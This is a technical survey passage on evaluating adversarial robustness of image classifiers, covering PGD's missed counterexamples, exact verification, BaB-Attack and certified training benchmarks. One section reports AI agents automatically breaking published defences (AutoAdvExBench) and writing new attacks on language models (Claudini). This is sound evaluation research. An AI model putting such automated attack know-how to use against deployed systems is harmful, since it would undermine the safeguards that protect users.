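The third failure was a programming error that Pintor and colleagues found in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries. They recommend checking a few images for the first two failures before running the full attack, since either could make the rest of the computation worthless. The last two remedies are hard to automate because someone has to design a new loss. Pintor and colleagues also caution that a stronger attack may exist even when all six measurements look normal.

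These measurements look for known faults. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, instead test whether an attack can find a counterexample that they know exists. For each test image, the procedure is as follows:

1. Sample some points well inside the box and some at its edge.
2. Keep all the network's layers except the last, and train a new last layer to separate the inner points from the edge points.
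3. Check that it separates them perfectly. Every edge point is then a counterexample, because the new classifier gives it a different class from the original image.
4. Run the original attack on this new classifier, and compare it with a random search that uses about as many queries.

An attack passes the test if it succeeds on at least 95% of the images. The attacks used in the original evaluations of eleven of thirteen published defences failed. Two of these eleven defences had not been broken before. For one, the attack found a counterexample on only 4% of the images, because a setting left on by mistake changed the network's behaviour during the attack. With the setting corrected and 75 steps instead of 20, the attack succeeded on every image and reduced the defence's accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%. The other defence tried to detect and reject altered images, but its developers had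 used an attack that ignored the detector. An attack on both the classifier and the detector reduced its accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

The test missed two faulty evaluations. In one, the program gave a sound attack the network's predicted class instead of the true class, so the attack sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. In the other, the planted counterexamples were so easy to find that random search succeeded more than 75% of the time. An attack can also fail the test and still break the real defence, as four of the improved attacks did. Zimmermann and colleagues advise starting with the hardest version of the test and making it easier until the attack passes. An evaluator could make the test easy enough for a weak attack to pass, so the comparison with random search is essential. Because all thirteen original evaluations were flawed, the study can't show how often the test would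 reject a good one.

### AI agents that write the attack

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests how far AI agents can now automate them. The benchmark contains 51 implementations of defences from research papers and 24 from a self-study course, which rewrote known defences as short, readable programs. An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and must alter the images within the usual radius. The defence is considered broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

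In the first version of the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 11 of the 51 research implementations (about 21%). It got 31 to run in the required form, obtained a gradient for 22 and made a one-step attack work on 13. So 29 of its 40 failures came before it had a gradient. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, mostly because the models kept calling functions that version did not have.

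The conference version by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) has higher scores:

| Attacker | Course exercises | Research code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

The first two models score almost equally on the exercises, but Opus 4 breaks more than twice as many of the research defences. These results date from mid-2025, and current agents would probably score higher because much stronger models have appeared since. A perfect score may be impossible, because an attack can reduce a robust network's accuracy to below half only if enough counterexamples exist. Other researchers had already broken some of the defences in the benchmark, but giving a model the published attack did not significantly improve its results, which suggests that memorised attacks explain little of the early scores.

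Agents can also devise attacks that are not designed for a specific defence. In *Claudini* (2026), agents wrote new algorithms for attacking language models, and these algorithms outperformed more than 30 existing methods.

### What the broken defences have in common, and what remains unknown

A successful attack refutes a particular claim about a defence, and the number of counterexamples needed depends on the claim. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026), which covers audits with deliberately planted weaknesses, notes that one counterexample refutes a certificate but not a reported robust accuracy, since that figure already allows for some failures. To refute a claim of 57% robust accuracy, an attack must find enough counterexamples to bring the accuracy below 57%.

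These cases do not show how often published evaluations are wrong. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so breaking all of them does not imply an error rate of 100%. Zimmermann and colleagues also studied thirteen defences, but other researchers had already broken eleven of them. Athalye and colleagues covered every paper that met their criteria, but only at one conference in one year. *AutoAdvExBench* started with 211 suitable papers, and its developers could get the code working for only 46. Researchers who try and fail to break a defence may also have little reason to publish the attempt.

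Adversarial training has held up much better than these defences. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes it as empirically robust. Attacks since 2018 have lowered the original CIFAR-10 network's accuracy only from 47% to about 44%, which suggests, but does not prove, that 44% is only modestly higher than its true accuracy under the strongest possible attack.

An evaluation that uses only attacks has no natural stopping point unless accuracy reaches 0%. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), computer security experts consider a defence robust if the strongest human attackers, with large computing budgets, cannot reliably get past it. Whether a defence meets that standard depends on who has attacked it so far. An evaluator who stops after another failed attack has run out of ideas or computing time, and inputs that defeat the defence may still exist.

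## Exact search as a check on attacks

On a small enough network, a complete verifier can determine whether each test image has an adversarial example within a given radius, so researchers can count the vulnerable images an attack missed. Tjeng and colleagues were the first to do this for an MNIST classifier at a radius of 0.1. Using a mixed-integer encoding, they found counterexamples for 4.38% of the test images, including the 1.89% that the network misclassified without any perturbation, and proved the other 95.62% robust. PGD succeeded on 4.11%, so accuracy measured under PGD was 0.27 percentage points too high. The run took about ten hours on eight processors, similar to the time needed to train the network on one GPU.

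### Counterexamples that PGD misses

Tjeng and colleagues obtained exact results for five MNIST networks. In the table, both "broken" columns include images that the network already misclassified before any attack. The last column gives PGD's failure rate on correctly classified images that have a counterexample.

| Training | Radius | Wrong without perturbation | Broken by PGD | Broken by exact search | Missed by PGD |
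|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 12% |
| Certified | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| Certified | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| Certified | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

The exact search broke every image that PGD broke. At a radius of 0.1, PGD missed about one breakable image in nine, which hardly changes the accuracy because so few images are breakable. At 0.4, it missed more than two in five. An evaluator using only PGD would have reported an accuracy of 60.78% for the last network, whose true adversarial accuracy is 51.02%.

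PGD tends to miss counterexamples that lie near the edge of the box. For four of these networks, Tjeng and colleagues compared the distance to each image's nearest counterexample with the result of PGD from one random start. PGD usually succeeded when that distance was small, but its success rate dropped sharply as the distance approached the radius. Their explanation is that a run succeeds only if the gradient leads from its starting point to a counterexample. Such starting points probably fill a large part of the box when the nearest counterexample is close to the original image, but may fill very little of it when that counterexample lies just inside the edge. They add that a network could be made to look robust under PGD by training it so that as many of its nearest counterexamples as possible lie just inside the radius.

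The number of counterexamples an exact search finds also depends on the solver, and a search that runs out of time can find fewer than an attack does. The results above come from Gurobi, a commercial solver. When Tjeng and colleagues tested the first network with GLPK, an open-source solver, it ran out of time on almost 4% of the images and found counterexamples for only 3.50%, fewer than PGD found.

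Whether exact search finishes depends more on how the network was trained than on its size. An adversarially trained network with the same architecture as the first one had an average of 546 unstable neurons per image, compared with 121, and took about 39 times as long to verify. Even then, Tjeng and colleagues could only establish that between 4.21% and 7.21% of its images were breakable, while PGD had broken 4.10%.

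PGD can miss a counterexample even with many steps and restarts. In their paper on interval bounds, Gowal and colleagues show a handwritten 8 that a small convolutional network still classified correctly after PGD took 200 steps from each of ten starting points, at a radius of 0.1. An exhaustive search of the same box found a version that the network classified as a 2. One image doesn't show how often PGD misses counterexamples, but it missed this one even though neither the network nor the radius was large.

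### Binarized networks

PGD overestimates robustness by different amounts for different networks, so it can rank them incorrectly. The clearest evidence comes from binarized networks. Their hidden neurons output only 0 or 1, and their weights are −1, 0 or 1, so a solver for logical formulas can check them quickly. In *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, Jia and Rinard (2020) built such a solver and determined whether several MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks were robust on each test image, taking less than 0.2 seconds per image on average.

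PGD can't use the true gradient of these networks, because a neuron that jumps from 0 to 1 has zero slope almost everywhere. It needs a substitute, as it did for thermometer encoding. Jia and Rinard trained one CIFAR-10 architecture with three different substitutes, where z is the neuron's input:

- The hard version passes the gradient through unchanged if z is between −1 and 1, and blocks it otherwise.
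- The smooth version multiplies the gradient by 1 − tanh²(z), which shrinks gradually as z moves away from 0.
- The adaptive version multiplies it by 1 − tanh²(αz), and chooses α before each pass through the training data so that PGD succeeds as often as possible.

A fourth network used the adaptive version and, in its last ten passes through the data, also trained on counterexamples that the verifier had found where PGD failed. These are the results at 8/255:

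| Substitute gradient | Clean | PGD | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 35.42% | 22.79% | 11.13% |
| Smooth | 38.79% | 24.98% | 14.70% |
| Adaptive | 35.17% | 24.69% | 20.08% |
| Adaptive, with the verifier's counterexamples | 35.00% | 26.41% | 22.55% |

The third network has slightly lower accuracy under PGD than the second, but its exact accuracy is more than five points higher. Choosing between them by PGD accuracy would therefore favor the less robust network.

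This comparison is flawed because PGD used each network's own substitute gradient, so the rows differ in the attack as well as the network. Another of Jia and Rinard's experiments is less open to this objection because it apparently used the adaptive gradient throughout. It varied the strength of a penalty that makes networks easier to verify. On CIFAR-10, between the weakest and the strongest penalty, accuracy under PGD fell from 27.06% to 24.69%, while exact accuracy rose from 19.28% to 20.08%. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, two of the networks had the same accuracy under PGD, 87.82%, but exact accuracies of 69.04% and 72.48%.

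Large errors also occur on ordinary ReLU networks. Jia and Rinard quote earlier results for a small MNIST network trained to encourage stable neurons. At a radius of 0.3, its accuracy under PGD was 92.05%. A verifier certified 80.68% of the images and ran out of time on 1.02%, so true adversarial accuracy was at most 81.70%, more than ten points below the PGD estimate.

### A verifier's search and an attack's search

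Exact search would be a more useful check if it worked on networks too large to verify completely. One way to extend it is to use branch and bound only to look for counterexamples, without trying to complete a proof. This requires a different order of search.

Suppose a verifier splits a box into two cases with lower bounds of −1.0 and −0.9 on the margin. The bound for the whole box is the lower of the two, so the verifier can improve it only by splitting the first case. If that gives −0.8 and −0.7, the overall bound becomes −0.9 and the verifier must split the second case next. Always splitting the case with the worst bound produces a wide, shallow tree. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) argue in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* that this order is unsuitable for finding counterexamples. A negative bound near the top of the tree may only reflect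 a loose relaxation, but at the bottom, where every neuron has a fixed state, the bound is exact and a negative value gives a counterexample. An attack should therefore go deep quickly, and it can leave most of the tree unexplored.

Verifiers also choose which neuron to split with the whole proof in mind. Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, try out several splits before committing to one. In one of their two verifiers, a split that settles the state of a other neurons in one case and b in the other scores

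ab / (a + b + 1)

A split that settles nine neurons in one case and one in the other scores about 0.8, while a split that settles five in each scores about 2.3. Balance matters because the verifier must eventually prove both cases. This reason doesn't apply to an attack, which needs a counterexample in only one of them. With this kind of lookahead, Davis and colleagues solved up to 57% more problems.

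### How BaB-Attack works

A combination of neuron states defines a region of the box in which a ReLU network is linear. Attacks that exploit these regions predate the method of Zhang and colleagues. Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, optimised directly over the linear regions and found smaller perturbations than a leading gradient attack did in 17 of 18 experiments, with improvements of up to 9%. Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, extended the method to large networks, where accuracy under their attack was similar to or significantly lower than accuracy under PGD.

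BaB-Attack, the method of Zhang and colleagues, adds a verifier's lower bounds, which can rule out whole groups of regions at once. It works as follows:

1. **Collect near misses.** The attack runs PGD from diversified starting points and keeps a pool of the points with the smallest positive margins. No two points in the pool may have the same combination of neuron states.
2. **Search downwards.** It splits on eight neurons at once, which gives 2⁸ = 256 cases, and computes a lower bound for each with α,β-CROWN. It discards every case with a positive bound, draws a limited number of the others at random, and splits each of those on eight more neurons. This is a beam search.
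3. **Dive.** Well before the beam reaches the bottom of the tree, the attack passes promising cases to a mixed-integer solver. To shrink the problem further, it also fixes the neurons on which the near misses agree.
4. **Search around a near miss.** Meanwhile, it takes one of the best near misses and fixes the neurons to their states at that point, except for those on which the pool disagrees. The solver then looks for the best states for the free neurons.
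5. **Update the pool.** If a solution has a negative margin, it is a counterexample and the attack stops. Otherwise the solution joins the pool if it is good enough, and the search continues.

The random draw in step 2 chooses a case with probability proportional to exp(−0.1·LB), where LB is the case's lower bound, so cases with very negative bounds are more likely to be drawn. The preference is slight when two bounds are close together. For example, a case with a bound of −0.5 is only about 2% more likely to be drawn first than one with −0.3. A very negative bound doesn't prove that the case contains a counterexample, and the randomness lets the search sometimes draw other cases first.

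The beam lets the attack search deep into the tree with much less computation. If the attack keeps 16 cases after each round, it reaches a depth of 80 levels in ten rounds by computing about 37,000 bounds. A full tree of that depth would have 2⁸⁰ cases, or about 10²⁴.

Steps 3 and 4 both use the pool as a guide to where counterexamples might be. Suppose that it holds three near misses and the network has six unstable neurons, with 1 for active and 0 for inactive:

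| Neuron | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First near miss | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second near miss | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Third near miss | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All three agree on neurons 1, 2, 4 and 5. If the attack fixes those four, the solver has only four combinations of states to check instead of 64. This is a guess, since every counterexample might have neuron 2 active, and then the smaller problem contains none. A verifier could not take this shortcut because its proof would not cover the excluded combinations.

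With backtracking, the beam search could eventually visit every case, which would make the method complete. Zhang and colleagues did not pursue this because it would usually take too much time and memory. They stop the search after at most an hour, and if it has found no adversarial example for an input by then, that input remains undecided.

### Results on eight networks

Zhang and colleagues tested eight networks on all 10,000 test images of MNIST or CIFAR-10. They first ran two strong versions of PGD, one aimed at each wrong class in turn and one with diversified starting points. Each used 1,000 steps and 500 restarts, so an image that survived both had been through at least a million gradient steps. They then ran AutoAttack and tried to certify the remaining images with α,β-CROWN. They use the term "hard instances" for the images that were still undecided.

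On these hard inputs, they compared BaB-Attack with a plain mixed-integer solver, allowing each method an hour per image. The solver used the tight neuron bounds from α-CROWN, which made it stronger than the original version by Tjeng and colleagues. The accuracies below are calculated from the reported image counts.

| Network | Radius | Hard inputs | Broken by solver | Broken by BaB-Attack | Attack accuracy before → after BaB-Attack | Certified |
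|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (MNIST) | 0.3 | 47 | 20 | 20 | 82.18% → 81.98% | 81.71% |
| B (MNIST) | 0.3 | 616 | 20 | 32 | 73.62% → 73.30% | 67.46% |
| C (CIFAR-10) | 2/255 | 151 | 3 | 3 | 48.99% → 48.96% | 47.48% |
| D (CIFAR-10) | 2/255 | 265 | 1 | 1 | 52.30% → 52.29% | 49.65% |
| E (CIFAR-10) | 2/255 | 914 | 3 | 6 | 53.49% → 53.43% | 44.35% |
| F (CIFAR-10) | 2/255 | 1,207 | 9 | 26 | 21.07% → 20.81% | 9.00% |
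| G (CIFAR-10) | 2/255 | 0 | – | – | 50.15% | 50.15% |
| H (CIFAR-10) | 8/255 | 1 | – | – | 22.44% | 22.43% |

BaB-Attack broke 88 of the 3,200 hard inputs on networks A to F, and the solver broke 56. Further attacks on the input broke far fewer. Square Attack with 20 restarts broke seven, AutoAttack with a larger compute budget broke two, and FAB with 50 restarts broke none. The 88 images are direct evidence that a million gradient steps can miss a counterexample even on a small network with no deliberate masking.

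Most of BaB-Attack's strength on network B comes from searching around near misses. Zhang and colleagues tested parts of the method on all 616 of that network's hard inputs, and on 20 inputs for network A:

| Parts in use | A, out of 20 | B, out of 616 |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search with random choices | 8 | 4 |
| Beam search guided by bounds | 16 | 6 |
| Guided beam search and diving | 16 | 10 |
| Guided beam search and search around near misses | 20 | 31 |
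| All parts | 20 | 32 |

The bounds doubled the number of successes on A but added only two on B. Searching around near misses added 25 on B. PGD may therefore be most useful on these inputs for supplying starting points for an exact search, even though it cannot break them itself. Zhang and colleagues found that restarting PGD from the near misses did not help, because gradient attacks had already optimised them.

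Networks G and H had almost no hard inputs. Zhang and colleagues took both networks, which had certified training, from Tjeng and colleagues. On G, the ordinary attacks and the verifier together decided every image, so true adversarial accuracy on the test set is exactly 50.15%, and no stronger attack could lower it. CTBench's network trained on interval bounds is similar, with 0.11% of its images undecided.

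The two studies together also show that stronger attacks removed all or nearly all of PGD's error on G and H. On G, Tjeng and colleagues' PGD gave an accuracy of 51.77%, which is 1.62 points too high, and the stronger attacks removed that error completely without any exact search. On H, they reduced the accuracy from 23.48% to 22.44%, within one image of the certified figure. PGD therefore failed on these two networks because the version used was weak, while the 88 images on the other networks had withstood much stronger attacks.

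### Cost and gain

The largest fall in attack accuracy was only 0.32 points, on network B. On network F, BaB-Attack found nearly three times as many counterexamples as the solver, but attack accuracy fell only from 21.07% to 20.81%. Certified accuracy is 9.00%, so a gap of 11.81 points remains between the two.

F is also an unusual network for testing robustness. The paper's main text groups it with the adversarially trained networks, but the appendix describes it as conventionally trained. Ordinary attacks had already found adversarial examples for 4,207 of the 6,314 images it classified correctly, so its low robustness was already clear.

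Successful runs averaged 36 to 167 seconds, depending on the network, compared with 66 to 2,210 seconds for the solver. Failed runs take most of the time. BaB-Attack spent about half an hour in total on the 26 images it broke on F. If each of the other 1,181 runs had used its full hour, they would have taken 49 days on one machine. Zhang and colleagues report that the attack usually finishes much sooner than the solver, so the real figure may be lower. They recommend first running attacks that need less compute, and designed the method for networks that a verifier can nearly handle, not for large vision models.

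The low success rate does not show that most of the remaining hard inputs are robust. BaB-Attack broke 43% of the hard inputs on network A, one of the smallest networks, where a search can cover more of the tree. On the other five networks it broke between 0.4% and 5.2%. Some of that difference may come from counterexamples that the search had no time to reach. The margins are also inconclusive. On images that every attack failed to break, BaB-Attack generally found points with noticeably smaller margins than the other attacks did, but these margins were still positive.

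BaB-Attack is therefore most useful inside a verifier. Zhang and colleagues report in a presentation of the method that they have added it to the α,β-CROWN verifier.

### Later searches for counterexamples

Later work has mostly kept the proof and changed the order in which a verifier visits its cases. ABONN, from Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, gives each unresolved case a score for how likely it is to contain a counterexample:

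λ·(depth / K) + (1 − λ)·(p / p_min)

Here p is the case's lower bound, p_min is the bound used to scale it, K is the number of neurons and λ sets the balance between the two terms. A more negative bound raises the score. Greater depth also raises it, because a bound that is still negative after many splits is less likely to be loose. ABONN uses Monte Carlo tree search, which adds a bonus for rarely visited branches. If it finds no counterexample, it works through every case, so it remains a complete verifier. On 552 problems, it was up to 15.2 times as fast as existing verifiers on MNIST and up to 24.7 times as fast on CIFAR-10.

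*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) presents Oliva, which uses the same two quantities. One version always follows the branch it rates most likely to contain a counterexample. The other sometimes picks a less likely branch, though less often as the search goes on, so repeated runs explore different parts of the tree. This helps in the same way as restarting PGD. On some of the slower problems, repeated runs found counterexamples where ABONN, which follows a fixed rule, found none.

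Search order matters most when a counterexample exists. For one CIFAR-10 network, the version of Oliva that follows the most suspicious branch was typically about 2.5 times as fast as its baseline on inputs with counterexamples. The two were about equally fast on robust inputs, as expected, because a proof has to cover every case whatever the order.

Oliva's lead over α,β-CROWN is harder to interpret. On the same network, Oliva solved 154 of 173 problems within 1,000 seconds each, and α,β-CROWN solved 58. But α,β-CROWN gets much of its speed from a graphics processor, and the test machine had an eight-core processor with no graphics processor listed. The baseline also took cases in order of arrival. In a network with thousands of neurons, ten extra levels barely change the depth term of Oliva's score, so the bound largely decides which case Oliva takes next. That is close to the worst-bound-first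 order that BaB-Attack's developers describe as normal for verifiers. A baseline that used this order might have been harder to beat.

Gradient attacks can also use neuron states without building a tree. The gradient is accurate only inside the current linear region, and even a small step may leave that region. *Activation-Descent Regularization for Input Optimization of ReLU Networks* (Yu and Gao, 2024) therefore gives every neuron a second, adjustable state between 0 and 1 and optimises these states together with the image. A penalty on differences between the adjustable and real states moves the image towards regions where the loss should be higher. This takes far less computation than branch and bound, but it provides no bounds, so it can't rule out any part of the box.

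None of these later results is directly comparable with the 88 images that BaB-Attack broke. Oliva's developers, for example, selected problems that needed at least one split, without excluding those that a gradient attack could have solved in seconds. Searching such problems faster helps a verifier, but it may not find counterexamples that a strong attack would miss.

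## Certifiably trained networks and the attack that is strongest on them

A complete verifier usually finishes its search on a certifiably trained network, which is one trained to be easy to verify. Once the search has finished on an input, no other attack can do better on that input. Mao and colleagues therefore consider the search the stronger attack on these networks. In CTBench, they use it as part of the attack on them and use AutoAttack only on adversarially trained networks. Whether they are right depends on how often the search finishes, which depends largely on how the training loss combines an attack with a bound.

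### Training losses between an attack and a bound

CTBench covers six certified training methods, which rely to different degrees on the loss from an attack and the loss from a bound:

- IBP training uses interval bounds alone, computed for the whole box.
- CROWN-IBP also uses only a bound. It computes intervals for the hidden layers and a tighter linear relaxation for the final output.
- SABR runs a PGD attack, draws a small box around the point it finds, and computes interval bounds for that small box only.
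- TAPS splits the network in two. It passes intervals through the first part and runs PGD within them on the second. The intervals overestimate the loss and the attack underestimates it, so the errors partly cancel.
- STAPS is TAPS starting from SABR's small box.
- MTL-IBP minimises a weighted average of the two losses, (1 − α)·L_PGD + α·L_IBP.

Only IBP and CROWN-IBP minimise a true upper bound on the worst-case loss. With the other four methods, a low training loss doesn't prove that the network is robust, so a verifier has to check the trained network.

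In *Certified Training*, Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022) introduced SABR to reduce the error in interval bounds. They found that most linear and convolutional layers widen the intervals by a factor of 10 to 100. ReLUs narrow them, but by much less, so the error grows exponentially with depth. They also proved that if a ReLU layer's inputs are more often negative than positive, its average output width grows more than proportionally with its input width. An input box one-tenth as wide therefore produces an average output width less than one-tenth as large.

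The half-width of SABR's small box is λε. At λ = 1 the method is ordinary IBP training, and as λ approaches 0 it becomes adversarial training. With λ = 0.1 and a radius of 2/255, each pixel value can vary by 0.2/255 around a centre that lies at most 1.8/255 from the original value. The position of the box during training strongly affects how many images can be certified. In a test with λ = 0.05 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, a verifier certified 61.0% when training placed the box around PGD's result, 58.2% when it used a one-step attack instead, and 27.4% when it left the box centred on the original image.

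Training with tighter bounds can lower certified accuracy. When Müller and colleagues replaced the intervals in SABR with CROWN-IBP's tighter bounds, certified accuracy fell from 61.0% to 56.7%. They cite earlier work that attributes this effect to tighter bounds making the loss harder to minimise.

In CTBench, Mao and colleagues set MTL-IBP's α to 0.01 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255. Even a weight of 0.01 can matter because the interval loss can be very large. If the attack loss were 0.8 and the interval loss 60, the weighted average would be 0.792 + 0.6, with over 40% coming from the interval loss. SABR's λ is also lower at the smaller radius, at 0.1 compared with 0.7. Training at 2/255 is therefore closer to adversarial training, and the search most often fails to finish at this radius.

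### Why fewer unstable neurons help the attack and the search

Mao and colleagues bracket the number of unstable neurons much as evaluators bracket adversarial accuracy. To get a lower bound, they sample 50 points in the box around an image and count the neurons that switch state. Interval bounds give an upper bound, because they identify every neuron that could possibly switch. These are the averages on CIFAR-10 at 2/255:

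| Training | Observed to switch | Possibly unstable |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.97% | 1.26% |
| TAPS | 1.00% | 1.68% |
| CROWN-IBP | 1.16% | 1.69% |
| STAPS | 1.32% | 2.64% |
| SABR | 1.37% | 2.82% |
| MTL-IBP | 1.53% | 3.42% |

Müller and colleagues used interval bounds on a PGD-trained network of the same type and could not rule out switching for 65.5% of its neurons.

When few neurons switch, the margin stays close to linear, so the gradient at one point remains a good guide for attacks across the box. Mao and colleagues found that MTL-IBP needs only a one-step attack during training in every setting except CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and that more steps reduced certified accuracy.

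When more neurons are stable, a verifier has fewer to split, and its bounds are tighter before it splits any, because stable neurons add no relaxation error. Even so, this seven-layer network has about 230,000 ReLUs on CIFAR-10, and 1% of them is 2,300, too many for a verifier to search every combination of their states. The verifier succeeds because its bounds settle most inputs long before it has fixed all the neurons.

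Certified training probably helps the verifier more than the attack. An attack is hindered only by neurons that actually switch, while a verifier is also hindered by neurons that never switch but that it cannot prove stable. On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, Mao and colleagues observed about three times as many switching neurons in a network trained with EDAC, a refined form of adversarial training, as in an IBP-trained one. In Müller and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, the share of possibly unstable neurons was 55 times as high after PGD training as after IBP training. The comparisons differ in dataset and training methods, so only the large gap between the two ratios is informative.

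### What CTBench leaves undecided

For certification, Mao and colleagues first try plain interval bounds, then CROWN-IBP's bounds, and finally MN-BaB on the images that remain, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per input. Their attack on certifiably trained networks combines PGD with the counterexamples that MN-BaB's branch and bound finds. The table shows the resulting gap between attack accuracy and certified accuracy, which is the undecided share, in percentage points:

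| Training | MNIST 0.1 | MNIST 0.3 | CIFAR-10 2/255 | CIFAR-10 8/255 | TinyImageNet 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| CROWN-IBP | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| TAPS | 0.06 | 0.71 | 1.35 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| STAPS | 0.03 | 0.72 | 1.88 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| SABR | 0.07 | 0.78 | 1.95 | 0.77 | 0.20 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.07 | 0.65 | 3.28 | 0.61 | 0.76 |

TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes. In 26 of the 30 cases, less than one point remains undecided. The four exceptions are all on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and use the methods that mix an attack into the loss.

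These gaps limit how many more images any attack could break. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the limit is 11 of the 10,000 test images for the IBP-trained network and 328 for the MTL-IBP one. There is no useful limit for the PGD-trained network, because MN-BaB certified none of the first ten images.

### Does completeness make the search stronger than AutoAttack?

Mao and colleagues call PGD plus branch and bound "slightly stronger" than AutoAttack on certifiably trained networks, and give its completeness as the reason. That argument is their only support for the claim, since they publish no table comparing the two attacks on the same networks.

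Part of the argument holds by definition, since AutoAttack cannot find a counterexample on an input where a complete search has finished without finding one. The search finishes on nearly all inputs of these networks, but AutoAttack might still find a counterexample on the few it leaves undecided.

Finally, the search can be strictly stronger than AutoAttack only if AutoAttack misses counterexamples on some inputs that the search finishes. Completeness doesn't guarantee this, because the two attacks tie if AutoAttack already breaks every vulnerable input. Ties may be common on certifiably trained networks, since strong gradient attacks and AutoAttack left at most one input undecided on each of the two such networks that Zhang and colleagues tested with BaB-Attack.

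Simple bookkeeping shows what would settle the matter. Let s be the number of inputs that only PGD plus the search breaks, a the number that only AutoAttack breaks, and N the number of test inputs. Then

AutoAttack accuracy − search accuracy = (s − a) / N

The search is the stronger attack if s is larger than a. Every input counted in a must be undecided in CTBench, because the search did not break it and a sound verifier could not have certified it. So a is at most 11 for the IBP-trained network and at most 328 for the MTL-IBP one.

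If AutoAttack missed 20 of the images that the search breaks on the MTL-IBP network but broke 30 of the 328 undecided ones, its attack accuracy would be 67.59%, compared with 67.69% for the search. AutoAttack would then be the stronger attack overall, even though only the search is complete. On the IBP-trained network, the search would be at least as strong as AutoAttack if it broke at least 11 images that AutoAttack missed.

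Any advantage MN-BaB's search has over AutoAttack could also come from extra computation. MN-BaB may run for 1,000 seconds on one input, whereas AutoAttack stops after at most 9,727 passes through the network. A fair test would give AutoAttack more restarts until it had run for a similar time.

The completeness argument does not apply to adversarially trained networks, because the search hardly ever finishes on them. CTBench uses AutoAttack on these networks, which is consistent with the argument but has the drawback of measuring the two groups of networks with different attacks.

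### How the verifier changes the picture

Whether a network counts as easy to verify depends heavily on the verifier. Mao and colleagues certified the same six CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255 in three ways:

| Training | IBP bounds | CROWN-IBP bounds | MN-BaB | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22% | 54.57% | 55.99% | 56.10% |
| CROWN-IBP | 49.92% | 54.86% | 57.11% | 57.28% |
| TAPS | 28.22% | 50.14% | 61.27% | 62.62% |
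| SABR | 12.12% | 44.79% | 63.61% | 65.56% |
| STAPS | 0.72% | 30.92% | 64.21% | 66.09% |
| MTL-IBP | 0.62% | 23.31% | 64.41% | 67.69% |

The ranking under interval bounds is the reverse of the ranking under MN-BaB. With interval bounds alone, the MTL-IBP network looks almost as hard to certify as a PGD-trained one, and the undecided share would be 67 points instead of 3.28. The limit on how far AutoAttack could lead would then be too loose to be useful.

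Müller and colleagues found the same pattern within SABR. As they reduced λ, the share of images that interval bounds could certify fell quickly. The share that MN-BaB could certify rose at first, because the networks became more accurate, and fell only when λ was too small. They conclude that provable robustness does not require the strong restrictions that IBP training places on a network. Methods such as MTL-IBP would have been of little use before verifiers like MN-BaB existed. Which complete verifier is used seems to matter much less, since a second one agreed with MN-BaB on almost every image.

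Papers on certified training often copy a rival's certified accuracy from its original publication, even when that work used a weaker verifier. Müller and colleagues therefore ran MN-BaB on the published networks of several methods, including COLT, an earlier combination of attacks and relaxations. MN-BaB supplied both the attack accuracy and the certified accuracy on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Attack, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Attack, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
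|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLT | 66.17% | 61.02% | 31.81% | 27.60% |
| CROWN-IBP | 59.58% | 58.19% | 33.33% | 33.18% |
| IBP | – | – | 35.43% | 35.30% |
| SABR | 65.76% | 62.57% | 35.70% | 35.25% |

Earlier work reported a certified accuracy of 53.97% for CROWN-IBP at 2/255. The better verifier probably accounts for most of the rise to 58.19%, although the published network did not exactly match its paper's results. SABR is still definitely more robust than CROWN-IBP on this test set, since its certified accuracy exceeds CROWN-IBP's attack accuracy. It is unclear whether SABR or COLT is more robust at 2/255, because COLT has slightly higher attack accuracy but MN-BaB certifies fewer images for it than for SABR.

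At 8/255, the common verifier removes SABR's published lead over IBP in certified accuracy. SABR's remaining advantage is clean accuracy, at 52.00% against 48.94%.

### SABR and PGD training at 8/255

Mao and colleagues report that certified training can beat PGD training even in accuracy under attack when the radius is large. In their example on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, SABR reaches 36.11% and PGD training reaches 35.93%, a difference of 18 images out of 10,000.

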